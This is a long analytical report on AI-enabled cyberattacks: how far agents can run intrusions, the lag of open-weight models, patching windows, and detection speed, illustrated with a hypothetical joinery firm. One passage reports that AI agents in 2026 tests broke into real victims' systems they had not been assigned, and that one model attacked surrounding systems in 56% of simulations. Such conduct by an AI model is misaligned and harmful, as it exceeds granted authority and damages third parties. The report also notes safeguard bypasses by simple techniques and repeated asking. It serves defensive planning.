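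Staying hidden for a long time is much harder to hand over to an AI agent. OpenAI's browser test took 41 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's slowest run on Zero Energy took nearly 59. A spy may want to stay in a ministry's network for six months, and success over two days is weak evidence that an agent could last that long. If the days are independent, an intruder with a 99% chance of going unnoticed each day has about a 16% chance of lasting 180 days. For an even chance, it needs about 99.6% a day. Passwords also change during that time, machines get replaced, and defenders learn from attacks elsewhere.

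Extortion is shorter but requires judgement. The extortionist has to decide how much Alder can pay, prove that it has the designs, and collect the money without being traced by the police. Some of this is routine writing, which models do well, but knowing what was actually stolen is harder. The 2025 espionage and the PaperCut campaign both produced false reports of success, and an agent that makes the same mistake in a ransom note has little leverage.

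OpenAI considers long operations when it assesses the danger from Astra. Its scenarios include the disruption of industrial systems and a major intrusion into international finance. For these, it asks how much the model would help an attacker by reducing the expertise, time or cost of chaining steps and sustaining an intrusion. A model could cut the cost of such an attack by 90% and still be unable to carry it out alone.

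During tests in the summer of 2026, agents broke into the systems of real victims they had chosen without being asked, so target selection can happen without a person. But they were trying to do well in an evaluation and had no other use for what they took, so these intrusions don't show that AI is becoming a complete attacker. In OpenAI's later simulation of the same situation, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra tried in none. This measures how inclined the models are to attack targets nobody assigned them, which is separate from how well they could run an operation they were assigned.

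### Mandiant in March and Google in November

Two judgements from Google seem to conflict. In March 2026, its Mandiant unit did not regard AI as the direct cause of 2025's breaches, but in November Google reported attacks with no human in the loop.

Both statements can be right because they concern different years and different questions. Mandiant was judging what caused breaches. If an attacker would have got in with a stolen password anyway, AI did not cause the breach, no matter how many commands an AI agent ran. Google was describing how one system, exploit_agent, worked, and did not say how many victims there were. A system can run without supervision and still account for very few of the year's breaches.

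Mandiant's judgement covers a year that ended before Mythos Preview, ARTEX and the PaperCut campaign, so it is poor support for scepticism about late 2026. Google's finding covers only the early part of an attack, so it doesn't show that a complete attacker exists. No documented case yet clearly contradicts the NCSC's 2025 forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, but the forecast looks much less secure than it did when the NCSC made it.

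### One person and many agents

The best-documented attacks support a more immediate concern about one person supervising many agents. A person directed the PaperCut campaign, and another sorted through the Bissa scanner's results. Guru and colleagues found the same tendency in a much larger group of banned accounts. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second, and less skilled attackers were increasingly using AI for live operations inside networks. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the rating measures how worrying an account's use of AI was, not whether its attacks succeeded. Still, the researchers expect the scaffold to become what separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest, and one capable person can build a scaffold that many others use.

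By a rough calculation, an attacker who only supervises agents could carry out many more intrusions than an expert working by hand. An expert needs 14 to 20 hours for an intrusion like The Last Ones, which allows two to three in a 40-hour week. If reliable enough agents did the work and a person made five ten-minute decisions for each victim, the same week would allow 48. An operator who approves a method once and runs it against a whole list of targets spends almost no time on each victim. The PaperCut campaign broke into 78 organisations in its first full hour, too many for a person to have considered one by one.

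When attackers use ordinary software to break into exposed machines, removing the last human decisions would add little, because the number of initial break-ins already depends mainly on how many machines are vulnerable and how fast the software can reach them. Defenders therefore have reason to close exposed services without waiting for proof that AI can carry out a complete attack on its own.

The ability to carry out an attack without human help matters more after the first break-in. The PaperCut attacker collected credentials from 280 installations but became domain administrator at only 12 organisations, apparently in part because they didn't follow up on every victim straight away. If follow-up had succeeded at a quarter of the 280, the attacker would have controlled about 70 domains. The attacker's limited attention may have spared some organisations, and a system that needs no supervision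 would not have that limit.

Alder should already expect someone to attack its print server using AI agents. A complete attacker would mainly change what happens in the hours and days afterward, because Alder could no longer hope that the intruder was asleep or too busy with other victims to come back.

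## How soon do ordinary attackers get frontier capability?

The Astra models that broke into Zero Energy had no restrictions on cyber work, and someone who wants to rob Alder Joinery can't just sign up for them. The same capability can still reach ordinary attackers, meaning those without a state's resources, in three ways. A developer may release an open-weight model that performs as well as the limited-access one. An attacker may misuse or steal access to the limited-access model. Or someone may build a tool around either kind of model that does the work that used to require skill.

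### How far open-weight models trail

The PaperCut attacker used a model from DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, so open models are already useful in real intrusions. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two open models with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. For each open model, AISI looked for a closed model that did about equally well on the same tests. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

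AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest eight require ten or more years in the field. AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, its 32-step cyber range.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
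| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months is for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model it had tested. It had measured 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every D months, and the best open model lags the best closed one by L months, the closed model can complete tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a 4-month lag gives a factor of 1.8 and a 7-month lag a factor of 2.8. An attacker using the best open model could therefore delegate tasks about a third to just over half as long as those the best closed model can complete.

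AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because AISI has few ranges and many narrow tasks. For defenders, the range result arguably deserves more weight, since an intrusion is more like a range than a narrow task. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked a particular skill or could not sustain a long plan.

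AISI also warns that open models may not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before that jump.

### Did open models repeat the April jump?

Adding 4 to 7 months to April means an open model should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Two strong open models appeared that summer, so we can check this estimate.

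Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview first did so in three of ten. But it reached only step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6 had got in February, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The lag is therefore about three months measured by first completion and about five months measured by average progress.

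Kimi K3 did worse at building exploits. ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, where the attacker can run code of their choice, while the best closed models reached it on about 20 tasks.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came much closer in August. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the company's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if people think open ones are dangerous,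 but it gains little from admitting that a rival has nearly caught up with the model it thought too risky to release widely.

Other results put GLM-5.3 further behind. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai's own figures for ExploitBench were 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. These percentages are higher than Anthropic's because the benchmark can give credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% without finishing any exploit. On Irregular's test of whole operations, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

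GLM-5.3's test results may also overstate its ability on unfamiliar software. Irregular separately tested the model on finding flaws in open-source code. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

Estimates of GLM-5.3's overall lag differ. The US standards institute NIST, which includes CAISI, puts it at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI's Barry gives a longer lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026, so on its measures open models are further behind in cyber than in general capability.

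Open models seem to have repeated part of the April jump when expected. They nearly match closed models at building exploits but are clearly behind in long operations. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to lower reliability over a long operation, including recovery from setbacks, than to missing security knowledge. Unfortunately for defenders, reliability has been improving quickly in closed models too. At the end of 2025, every model with a published result scored zero on Irregular's scenarios.

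### Misused and stolen access

An attacker who can use a closed model doesn't have to wait for an open one. The simplest method is to open an ordinary account and lie, as the 2025 espionage group did. A developer can ban such accounts, but only after noticing what their owners are doing.

Stolen access is harder to deal with because the account belongs to a real customer. The customer pays the bill, and a ban hurts the customer more than the thief. The thief can resell the access, so one stolen password may serve several attackers who could not have opened accounts themselves. Amazon's decoy systems recorded agents searching for these passwords.

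A stolen account from an ordinary customer still comes with the developer's monitoring and safeguards, so it offers a criminal little more than signing up under a false name would. A stolen account from an organisation with permission to use the unrestricted model is far more useful. Each organisation that a developer approves therefore gives another defender a good tool, but also gives criminals another place to steal access from.

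Theft of the weights themselves would be worse, because the thief would have everything that an open release provides, including freedom from monitoring, and the developer could not take the copy back. Such a theft is probably beyond most ordinary attackers, but they could get the weights later if the thief passed them on.

Open models may also catch up through distillation, which here means training them on closed models' answers. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, according to The Decoder. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Neither claim has public proof. If true, they could help explain why open models lag more in cyber than in general, because a closed model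 that refuses cyber requests produces few answers to copy.

Z.ai instead attributes GLM-5.3's skill to further training, CNA reports. The company says it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and trained it further in longer and more varied task environments. The two releases were about two months apart. If that is right, extra training can add a lot of cyber skill to an existing model, and stricter control of closed models would do little to prevent it.

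### From chatbots to agents

Access to a capable model helps attackers only if they can use it effectively. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to test whether AI helps less skilled people carry out attacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half could use chatbots, including GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. Both groups attempted three end-to-end practice attacks.

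The chatbots made little difference. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the measured benefits were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. It helped novices most with the opening questions, perhaps by teaching them basic skills or keeping them motivated. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times.

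These results are only weak evidence that chatbots were harmless. If half the participants were novices, each group would have had about 39 novices, and an 18-point difference between groups that small could well be due to chance. A larger trial might have shown that the benefit was real.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code agents using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, which were publicly available in April 2026 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours. The prompts given to the agents contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person did little except deal with processes that had stopped responding.

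Both the models and the way of using them changed between the two studies, so it is impossible to say how much each change contributed. The change of method must have mattered a good deal, though. A novice with a chatbot has to understand its advice, type the commands, and describe what went wrong. An agent does all three itself, so the novice's inexperience is much less of an obstacle.

RAND's published summary describes no novices in the second study, so the claim that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same is an inference, though a fairly small one for undefended practice systems like these. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". They also saw one agent save time and money by using what another agent had left on a target. If Alder's technician only partly cleans up after one intruder,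 the next may be able to use what remains.

A novice with an agent still lacks some things that professionals have. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon (here, how long the attacker can sustain the effort). An agent mostly supplies the first two. For example, someone who has never sold stolen designs would still have to find a buyer for Alder's.

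### What a run costs

At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5. AISI estimates the same run at $46 with GLM-5.2, which came out about seven months later and got about as far, so the price of that level of skill fell by nearly half. The run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but that model did not get as far, so this larger drop overstates how much cheaper the same work became.

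These are prices per run, and an attacker cares about the price of a success. If a run costs c, succeeds with probability s, and each attempt is independent, the average cost of one success is:

c / s

A model that costs $85 a run and succeeds 60% of the time costs about $142 per success. A model that costs $1.19 a run would match that cost per success with a success rate of only 0.84%. But a cheap model that always gets stuck at the same step never succeeds, no matter how many times it is run.

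The saving is more reliable on work that both models can do. On narrow tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. At those prices, $1,000 would pay for 80 tasks with Opus 4.5 and more than 3,500 with V4-Pro. The difference matters most to an attacker with many targets. For a single intrusion, even $85 is trivial compared with the cost of the 14 to 20 hours of expert work that AISI's range represents.

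Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention. That attention came from Anthropic's researchers, and a novice might have needed longer.

Attackers may have to pay more than the advertised price for an open model, because the developer can monitor anyone who uses the model through its own service. To avoid that, an attacker has to run a private copy, and GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, is far too large for an ordinary office computer. The attacker can rent or steal the computing power, but this adds some expense and effort.

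### Staged access

A developer that expects others to catch up can let defenders use a model first. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic later offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI restricts cyber work in the public version of GPT-6 Astra, and both companies require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

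Defenders' head start lasts until attackers get a comparable model. If GLM-5.3 counts as comparable to Mythos Preview, defenders had between four and five months. They can find many flaws in that time, but Alder benefits only once its technician has installed the fixes.

One developer's decision to withhold a model also doesn't stop others from releasing theirs. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights after holding them back for about two weeks for safety work. It had argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, a fair complaint about a system that favours large organisations. Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but that restriction is hard to enforce when people can download and alter the model.

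Open models' safeguards have performed poorly in tests. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models. Anthropic was testing its own products in that comparison, but others have found open models equally compliant. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI overcame V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

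How soon ordinary attackers get frontier capability also depends on whether closed models' safeguards hold. CNA describes Mythos as a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. A reliable way around those safeguards would therefore give an ordinary Fable 5 customer much of the capability that Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations.

### When an open model might match Astra

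OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Adding AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months suggests that ordinary attackers will get its level of capability between January and April 2027. The NCSC expects this at some point during 2027, which is compatible but less precise. An organisation that plans for the end of the year could be eight months late.

| Lag | When an open model would match Astra |
|---|---|
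| 4 months (AISI's shorter estimate, and NIST's for GLM-5.3) | January 2027 |
| 7 months (AISI's longer estimate, and the top of Barry's range) | April 2027 |
| 10 months (the longest lag AISI measured in 2025) | July 2027 |

The earlier dates are more plausible for building exploits, where GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview within five months. April or later seems more likely for breaking into a network like Zero Energy, because open models have lagged further behind on long operations.

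Distilling or further training an existing open model could bring the date forward. A better scaffold or a larger token budget might also let a somewhat weaker model do the same job. Theft of Astra's weights could make the date irrelevant for whoever had them, and attackers with stolen access to an unrestricted version would not have to wait.

Ordinary attackers would get frontier capability later if the gains in Mythos Preview and Astra prove harder to copy than earlier ones, a possibility AISI raised. Chinese developers might also cause a delay by keeping their strongest cyber models closed. Z.ai took the risk seriously enough to pause for two weeks, but it did not withhold the weights.

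Attackers would still need to build a new model into their tools. They were using ARTEX by the month after its release, which suggests they can do this quickly.

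## How long can a published flaw stay unpatched?

An attacker with a capable model and a ready-made toolkit still needs a way into the network, and software flaws are now the most common one. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which summarises the company's annual study of breaches, reports that 31% begin this way, ahead of stolen credentials for the first time. Once a software maker publishes a fix, a customer's safety depends on installing it before an attacker works out which flaw it repairs.

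### What a fix gives away

Comparing a program before and after an update shows roughly where the flaw was, and the maker's notes narrow the search. Makers can hardly avoid revealing this information, because customers need the new code to protect themselves and the notes to judge how urgent the update is.

Suppose Alder's print software has a million lines of code and an update changes 400 of them. An attacker looking for the n-day has only those 400 lines to read and knows the flaw is there, while one looking for a zero-day has to consider all million lines and may find nothing after weeks of work. The attacker looking for the n-day can also test an attack on both versions. If it works on the old version and fails on the new one, it has very probably hit the right flaw.

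This makes the job well suited to AI agents. As in a capture-the-flag puzzle, the solver knows that an answer exists and can tell when an attempt is right. Agents' puzzle scores therefore probably predict their performance on this job better than on the rest of an intrusion.

Hindustan Times reports that Google's researchers found attackers now use AI for the two slowest parts of the work: comparing the patched and unpatched versions, and turning the difference into a working attack. Agents save less time finding vulnerable machines, which ordinary scanners already did quickly. After PaperCut disclosed its flaws in August, security researchers used AI to build working attacks within a day. The criminal behind the PaperCut campaign did not start until the fourth day, according to GreyNoise's timeline.

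Attackers can sometimes start before the official fix is released. PHP, a programming language behind many websites, received a fix on 21 October 2026, but a video of an attack and an early copy of the corrected code were already public. For a while, attackers could compare the corrected code with the old version, but most defenders had nothing to install. In the days afterwards, people posted hundreds of supposed attacks that did not work, most of them probably written with AI, and security teams had to test them to rule them out.

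### How long defenders take

In Verizon's latest data, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw, up from 32 days a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The count starts when an organisation detects the flaw on its systems. The data cover flaws that attackers are known to use, as listed in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

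The 43-day median probably understates how long flaws stay unpatched. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in the study fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median presumably covers only the flaws they fully fixed, because a median over all the flaws would not exist if most were never fully fixed.

Qualys, a security company that contributed data to Verizon's study, gives a much shorter median of 9 days. The two figures are compatible because Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately and includes only those that were eventually fixed. A company that patched half of its 100 affected machines within 9 days and the last one on day 43 would fit both figures.

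That 9-day median did not change between 2024 and 2025, but the backlog grew. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, explains that the number of machine-level flaws to fix rose by 78%, from about 296 million to 527 million. Alder's technician could have the same problem. If 12 updates arrive each week and the technician has time for ten, the technician may install those ten promptly, but after a year 104 others will be waiting. The "patch wave" that the NCSC expects would add to a backlog that is already growing.

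Verizon suggests that the data may show a "speed of light", or upper limit, for patching that relies on human decisions. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has a reason to favour that interpretation. In its own data, staff computers typically get updates in under 14 days, while a 2023 flaw in Cisco's network equipment took a median of 232 days to patch. The slower systems could therefore improve a lot before reaching any natural limit.

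### The count of 52 flaws

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) compares the date of the first confirmed attack on each of 52 prominent flaws with the average time organisations took to patch it. Attackers were faster on 46 of the flaws (88%).

Faster patching could not have won all 46 lost races. Attackers exploited 26 of the flaws before anyone disclosed them and another three on the day of disclosure. Defenders had a head start on the other 23 flaws but still lost the race on 17. For one flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software, the first attack came 71 days after disclosure, while the median time to patch was 125 days.

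The comparison makes defenders look worse than they are in some respects. The first attack anywhere in the world rarely hits a particular company, so many organisations that "lost" had not yet faced an attacker. A few very slow machines can also raise the average a lot. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a common programming toolkit, the median was 49 days and the average was 266. Qualys acknowledges that it chose flaws with complete records, which may favour the most notorious ones.

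The same Qualys report cites Google's calculation that the mean time to exploitation fell from −1 day in 2024 to −7 days in 2025. This mean mixes zero-days with n-days, so it is a poor measure of how fast attackers work from a published fix. If attackers use one flaw 60 days before disclosure and another 40 days after it, the mean is −10 days, even though customers had 40 days to fix the second.

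All these figures come from 2025 or earlier, before Mythos Preview, ARTEX and the PaperCut campaign. They are good evidence of how slowly organisations patch, but not of how quickly attackers with current agents can exploit a new flaw.

### The patch-window calculation

A simple model shows how the two speeds interact. If the number of unpatched systems halves every h days, the share still open t days after the fix is:

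U(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If h, the time it takes to patch half of the systems, is 43 days, about 94% are still unpatched on day four, when the PaperCut attacker began work. If h is two days, 25% are. The model assumes that organisations patch the same fraction of the remaining systems every day, which is about 1.6% when h is 43 days and about 29% when h is two days.

Using 43 days for h is a rough choice, because Verizon measured how long organisations take to finish a flaw and not how long half of all systems take. Qualys tracked the share that stayed open, which allows a check:

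| Days | Model, halving every 43 days | Model, halving every 2 days | Still open in Qualys's 2025 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 25% | About 75% (interpolated) |
| 7 | 89% | 9% | 68% |
| 28 | 64% | Under 0.01% | 35% |
| 91 | 23% | Almost none | 21% |
| 364 | 0.3% | Almost none | 9% |

Qualys counts from the day CISA lists a flaw, when organisations have already patched about 14% of systems, so the columns do not start from quite the same point. Even so, the data clearly contradict the assumption of a constant patching rate. The number of unpatched systems halves about every three weeks in the first four weeks, every 82 days between day 28 and day 91, and about every ten months in the second half of the year. Organisations patch the easy machines first, so the rest are increasingly forgotten servers and equipment that nobody wants to restart, which could easily include Alder's print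 server.

In this model, organisations that patch quickly lose the most protection when attacks start sooner. Suppose agents allow attacks to begin on day four instead of day 14. Among organisations that halve their unpatched systems every 43 days, the attacker finds only about 17% more targets, since most systems were still unpatched on day 14 anyway. Among those that halve them every two days, the attacker finds 32 times as many. The slower group still remains far more exposed in total.

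### Official deadlines

In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced its older patching rules for US federal agencies with a directive called BOD 26-04, partly because AI may shorten the time between a fix and its exploitation. An agency answers four yes-or-no questions about each flaw. They concern whether the system is open to the internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, and whether the attack gives full control. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out the deadline for each combination:

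| System, attack and resulting control | On CISA's list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-facing, automatable, full | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days |
| Internet-facing, automatable, partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Internet-facing, not automatable, full | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Internet-facing, not automatable, partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| Internal, automatable, full | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 60 days |
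| Internal, automatable, partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| Internal, not automatable, full or partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

The check for intruders matters because a patch does not remove anyone who has already broken in. An intruder who copied passwords from the print server on Monday can still use them after the technician installs the patch on Tuesday.

If AI agents let attackers reliably automate attacks that used to need an expert at each target, patching deadlines will shorten without any change to the rules. The deadline for an unlisted flaw would fall from 14 days to three if the flaw gives full control of an internet-facing system, and from 60 days to 14 if it gives partial control.

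The directive does not bind Alder, but Alder's technician could still use the table. A flaw like PaperCut's, on a server open to the internet, would get a three-day patching deadline from the start. Patching within three days of the 27 August advisory would have beaten the attacker who began on 31 August, but not one who worked as fast as the researchers did.

Other agencies recommend acting faster. In May, India's computer emergency team asked organisations to fix actively exploited flaws on internet-facing systems "within 12 hours where feasible", Hindustan Times reports. In December, the NCSC's Peter Haigh advised organisations to deal with flaws in their connected systems "within hours, not days", in the words of Infosecurity Magazine. Both are recommendations, and dealing with a flaw can mean blocking access to it until a patch is ready.

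Organisations patch much more slowly than the new deadlines require. In Qualys's data, roughly 78% of systems are still unpatched three days after CISA lists a flaw. To get from all systems unpatched to 5% in three days, an organisation would have to halve the number every 17 hours. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worries that companies will treat them as a schedule everyone should follow. Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to adopt them, so it is too early to know how many can comply.

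### The case against simply patching faster

Any update may contain a fault, break other software or fail to close the flaw completely. PaperCut's fix came in three successive releases, and each new release means another round of testing and installation. A technician who skips the tests to save time may install an update that stops the printers.

Whether to test an update before installing it depends on the machine, so a single deadline for all systems would be a mistake. As an invented example, suppose an untested update has a 2% chance of causing a fault, testing takes ten days, and a break-in would cost Alder £200,000. On the exposed print server, a fault would cost £5,000 and the chance of a break-in is 1% a day, so installing at once has an expected cost of £100 and waiting has an expected cost of about £19,000. On a factory controller that outsiders cannot reach, a fault would stop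 production and cost £100,000, but the chance of a break-in is only 0.01% a day, so installing at once has an expected cost of £2,000 and waiting about £200.

Some systems also cannot restart as soon as a fix appears, because factories, hospitals and water companies have to schedule interruptions. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* treats the risk that an urgent patch will disrupt an industrial process as a serious objection to patching faster.

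Patching everything immediately would also waste effort. Of the 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025, Qualys counted 357 that were remotely exploitable, had working public exploit code and were already being used in attacks. That number will probably rise as agents make exploits easier to develop, so ignoring the rest would be risky. Still, a technician with time for ten updates a week should choose them carefully.

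Some versions have no fix to install. In October 2026, attacks on French supermarket systems affected about 700 shops. Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controllers, said that most of the systems that failed were older models that no longer received patches. The case shows how much equipment can stay in use after its maker stops supporting it. Investigators have not confirmed how the attackers got in, so it is not known whether missing patches were the cause. There is also no public evidence that the attackers used AI agents.

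### What covers the gap

The quickest protection is usually to stop outsiders reaching the vulnerable system. Alder's technician could block the print server from the internet in minutes, and sales staff could do without remote printing for a week. After the supermarket attacks, France's incident-response agency similarly advised operators to take the controllers' management pages off the public internet and restore access through protected networks.

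In CISA's table, taking the print server off the internet would extend the deadline for an unlisted flaw from three days to 60. Once attackers were using the flaw and CISA listed it, the deadline would return to three days, because an intruder who got into the office by another route could still attack the server from inside.

Staff often reach protected services through a virtual private network (VPN), but its gateway has to face the internet and can itself be attacked. Qualys found that attackers had exploited most of the firewall, VPN and similar device flaws in its sample before disclosure. Putting ten services behind one gateway exposes fewer systems to the internet, but the technician then has to patch that gateway before almost anything else.

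Filtering helps when a service has to stay online. A web application firewall can block requests that look like a known attack, as one did during the PaperCut campaign. But an agent that can rewrite a failed attempt may find a version the filter doesn't recognise, so a filter is better as a way to gain days than as a substitute for the fix.

These measures save time only if somebody can use them immediately. If the technician needs the managing director's permission to take a service offline, and the director is on a plane, it stays exposed. *Eurasia Review* recommends deciding in advance who can order emergency restrictions, which services must keep running and which temporary measures are acceptable. It also suggests measuring the time from a usable warning to a restriction that somebody has checked, because a quarterly count of installed patches doesn't show how long each system was exposed.

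Suppose one organisation halves its unpatched systems every 43 days and puts reliable restrictions on 90% of those still waiting, while another halves them every two days and restricts none. On day four, about 9% of the first organisation's systems are open to attack, compared with 25% of the second's. The second is nearly level by day six and does better after that, so restrictions reduce exposure in the first week but do not replace patching.

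### Flaws with no fix yet

None of these measures stops a zero-day. There is no update to install, a filter built for known attacks may not block a new one, and nobody orders an emergency restriction without a warning. Permanently taking a service off the internet reduces the number of people who can attack it, but some services have to stay reachable.

Much of the exposure to a flaw can come before it is disclosed, as happened with Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool. Qualys calculated that an average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines and about 33,000 machine-days of exposure, which is the number of machines multiplied by the days each stayed vulnerable. About 12,000 of those machine-days fell in the 30 days before disclosure, so patching every machine on the day of disclosure would have prevented less than two-thirds of the exposure.

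Zero-days are also becoming more common. Google counted an average of 11 a month in 2026, up from eight in 2025, with 22 in August. NCSC New Zealand's guidance on frontier AI discusses zero-days under the heading "Assuming compromise", which is a sensible way to plan for them. An intruder may already be on the print server when the first warning arrives, no matter how quickly Alder patches.

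## How fast must an intrusion be detected and contained?

If an intruder is already on Alder Joinery's print server, the technician has to notice, decide what to do and cut the intruder off before the intruder reaches their goal. The condition for success is:

T_detect + T_decide + T_contain < T_goal

T_detect is the time from the intruder's first access until a person or a program recognises the intrusion. T_decide is the time from then until somebody orders a response, and T_contain is how long the response takes to stop the intruder from advancing. T_goal, the time from first access until the intruder reaches its goal, depends on what the goal is. An intruder may need minutes to reach a second machine and hours to copy the furniture designs, so a defence can be too slow to protect the second machine and still save the designs.

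Alder can also win by making T_goal longer, which is what dividing its network into segments does.

### How long intruders take

Breakout time is the usual measure of an intruder's speed. CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attacker began copying data out within four minutes.

These figures cover criminals in general, whether or not they used AI. CrowdStrike credits AI with the acceleration, but breakout times were falling well before criminals had AI agents. The average was 118 minutes in 2018, according to iXBT's *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*, and 98 minutes in 2021, according to Business Standard. A blog post, *Attack window compression* (2025), gives 84 minutes for 2022 and 62 for 2023. CrowdStrike says intruders were 65% faster in 2025 than in 2024, which implies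 an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. AI may well explain part of the recent drop, but we can't tell how much from the averages.

Security teams have long aimed for the "1-10-60" benchmark of one minute to detect a threat, ten to investigate it and 60 to remediate it, or 71 minutes in total (Security Today, 2026).

| Year | Average breakout time | Time to spare after a 71-minute response |
|---|---|---|
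| 2018 | 118 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 2021 | 98 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | 9 minutes too late |
| 2024 | About 48 minutes | About 23 minutes too late |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | 42 minutes too late |

The comparison is a little unfair to defenders, because remediation can include cleanup, and a team that disconnects the machine first contains the intruder well before finishing the cleanup.

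The average also hides how much intruders vary. Suppose, for illustration, that breakout times follow an exponential distribution with average m. A response that takes t minutes is then in time for this share of intrusions:

e^(−t/m)

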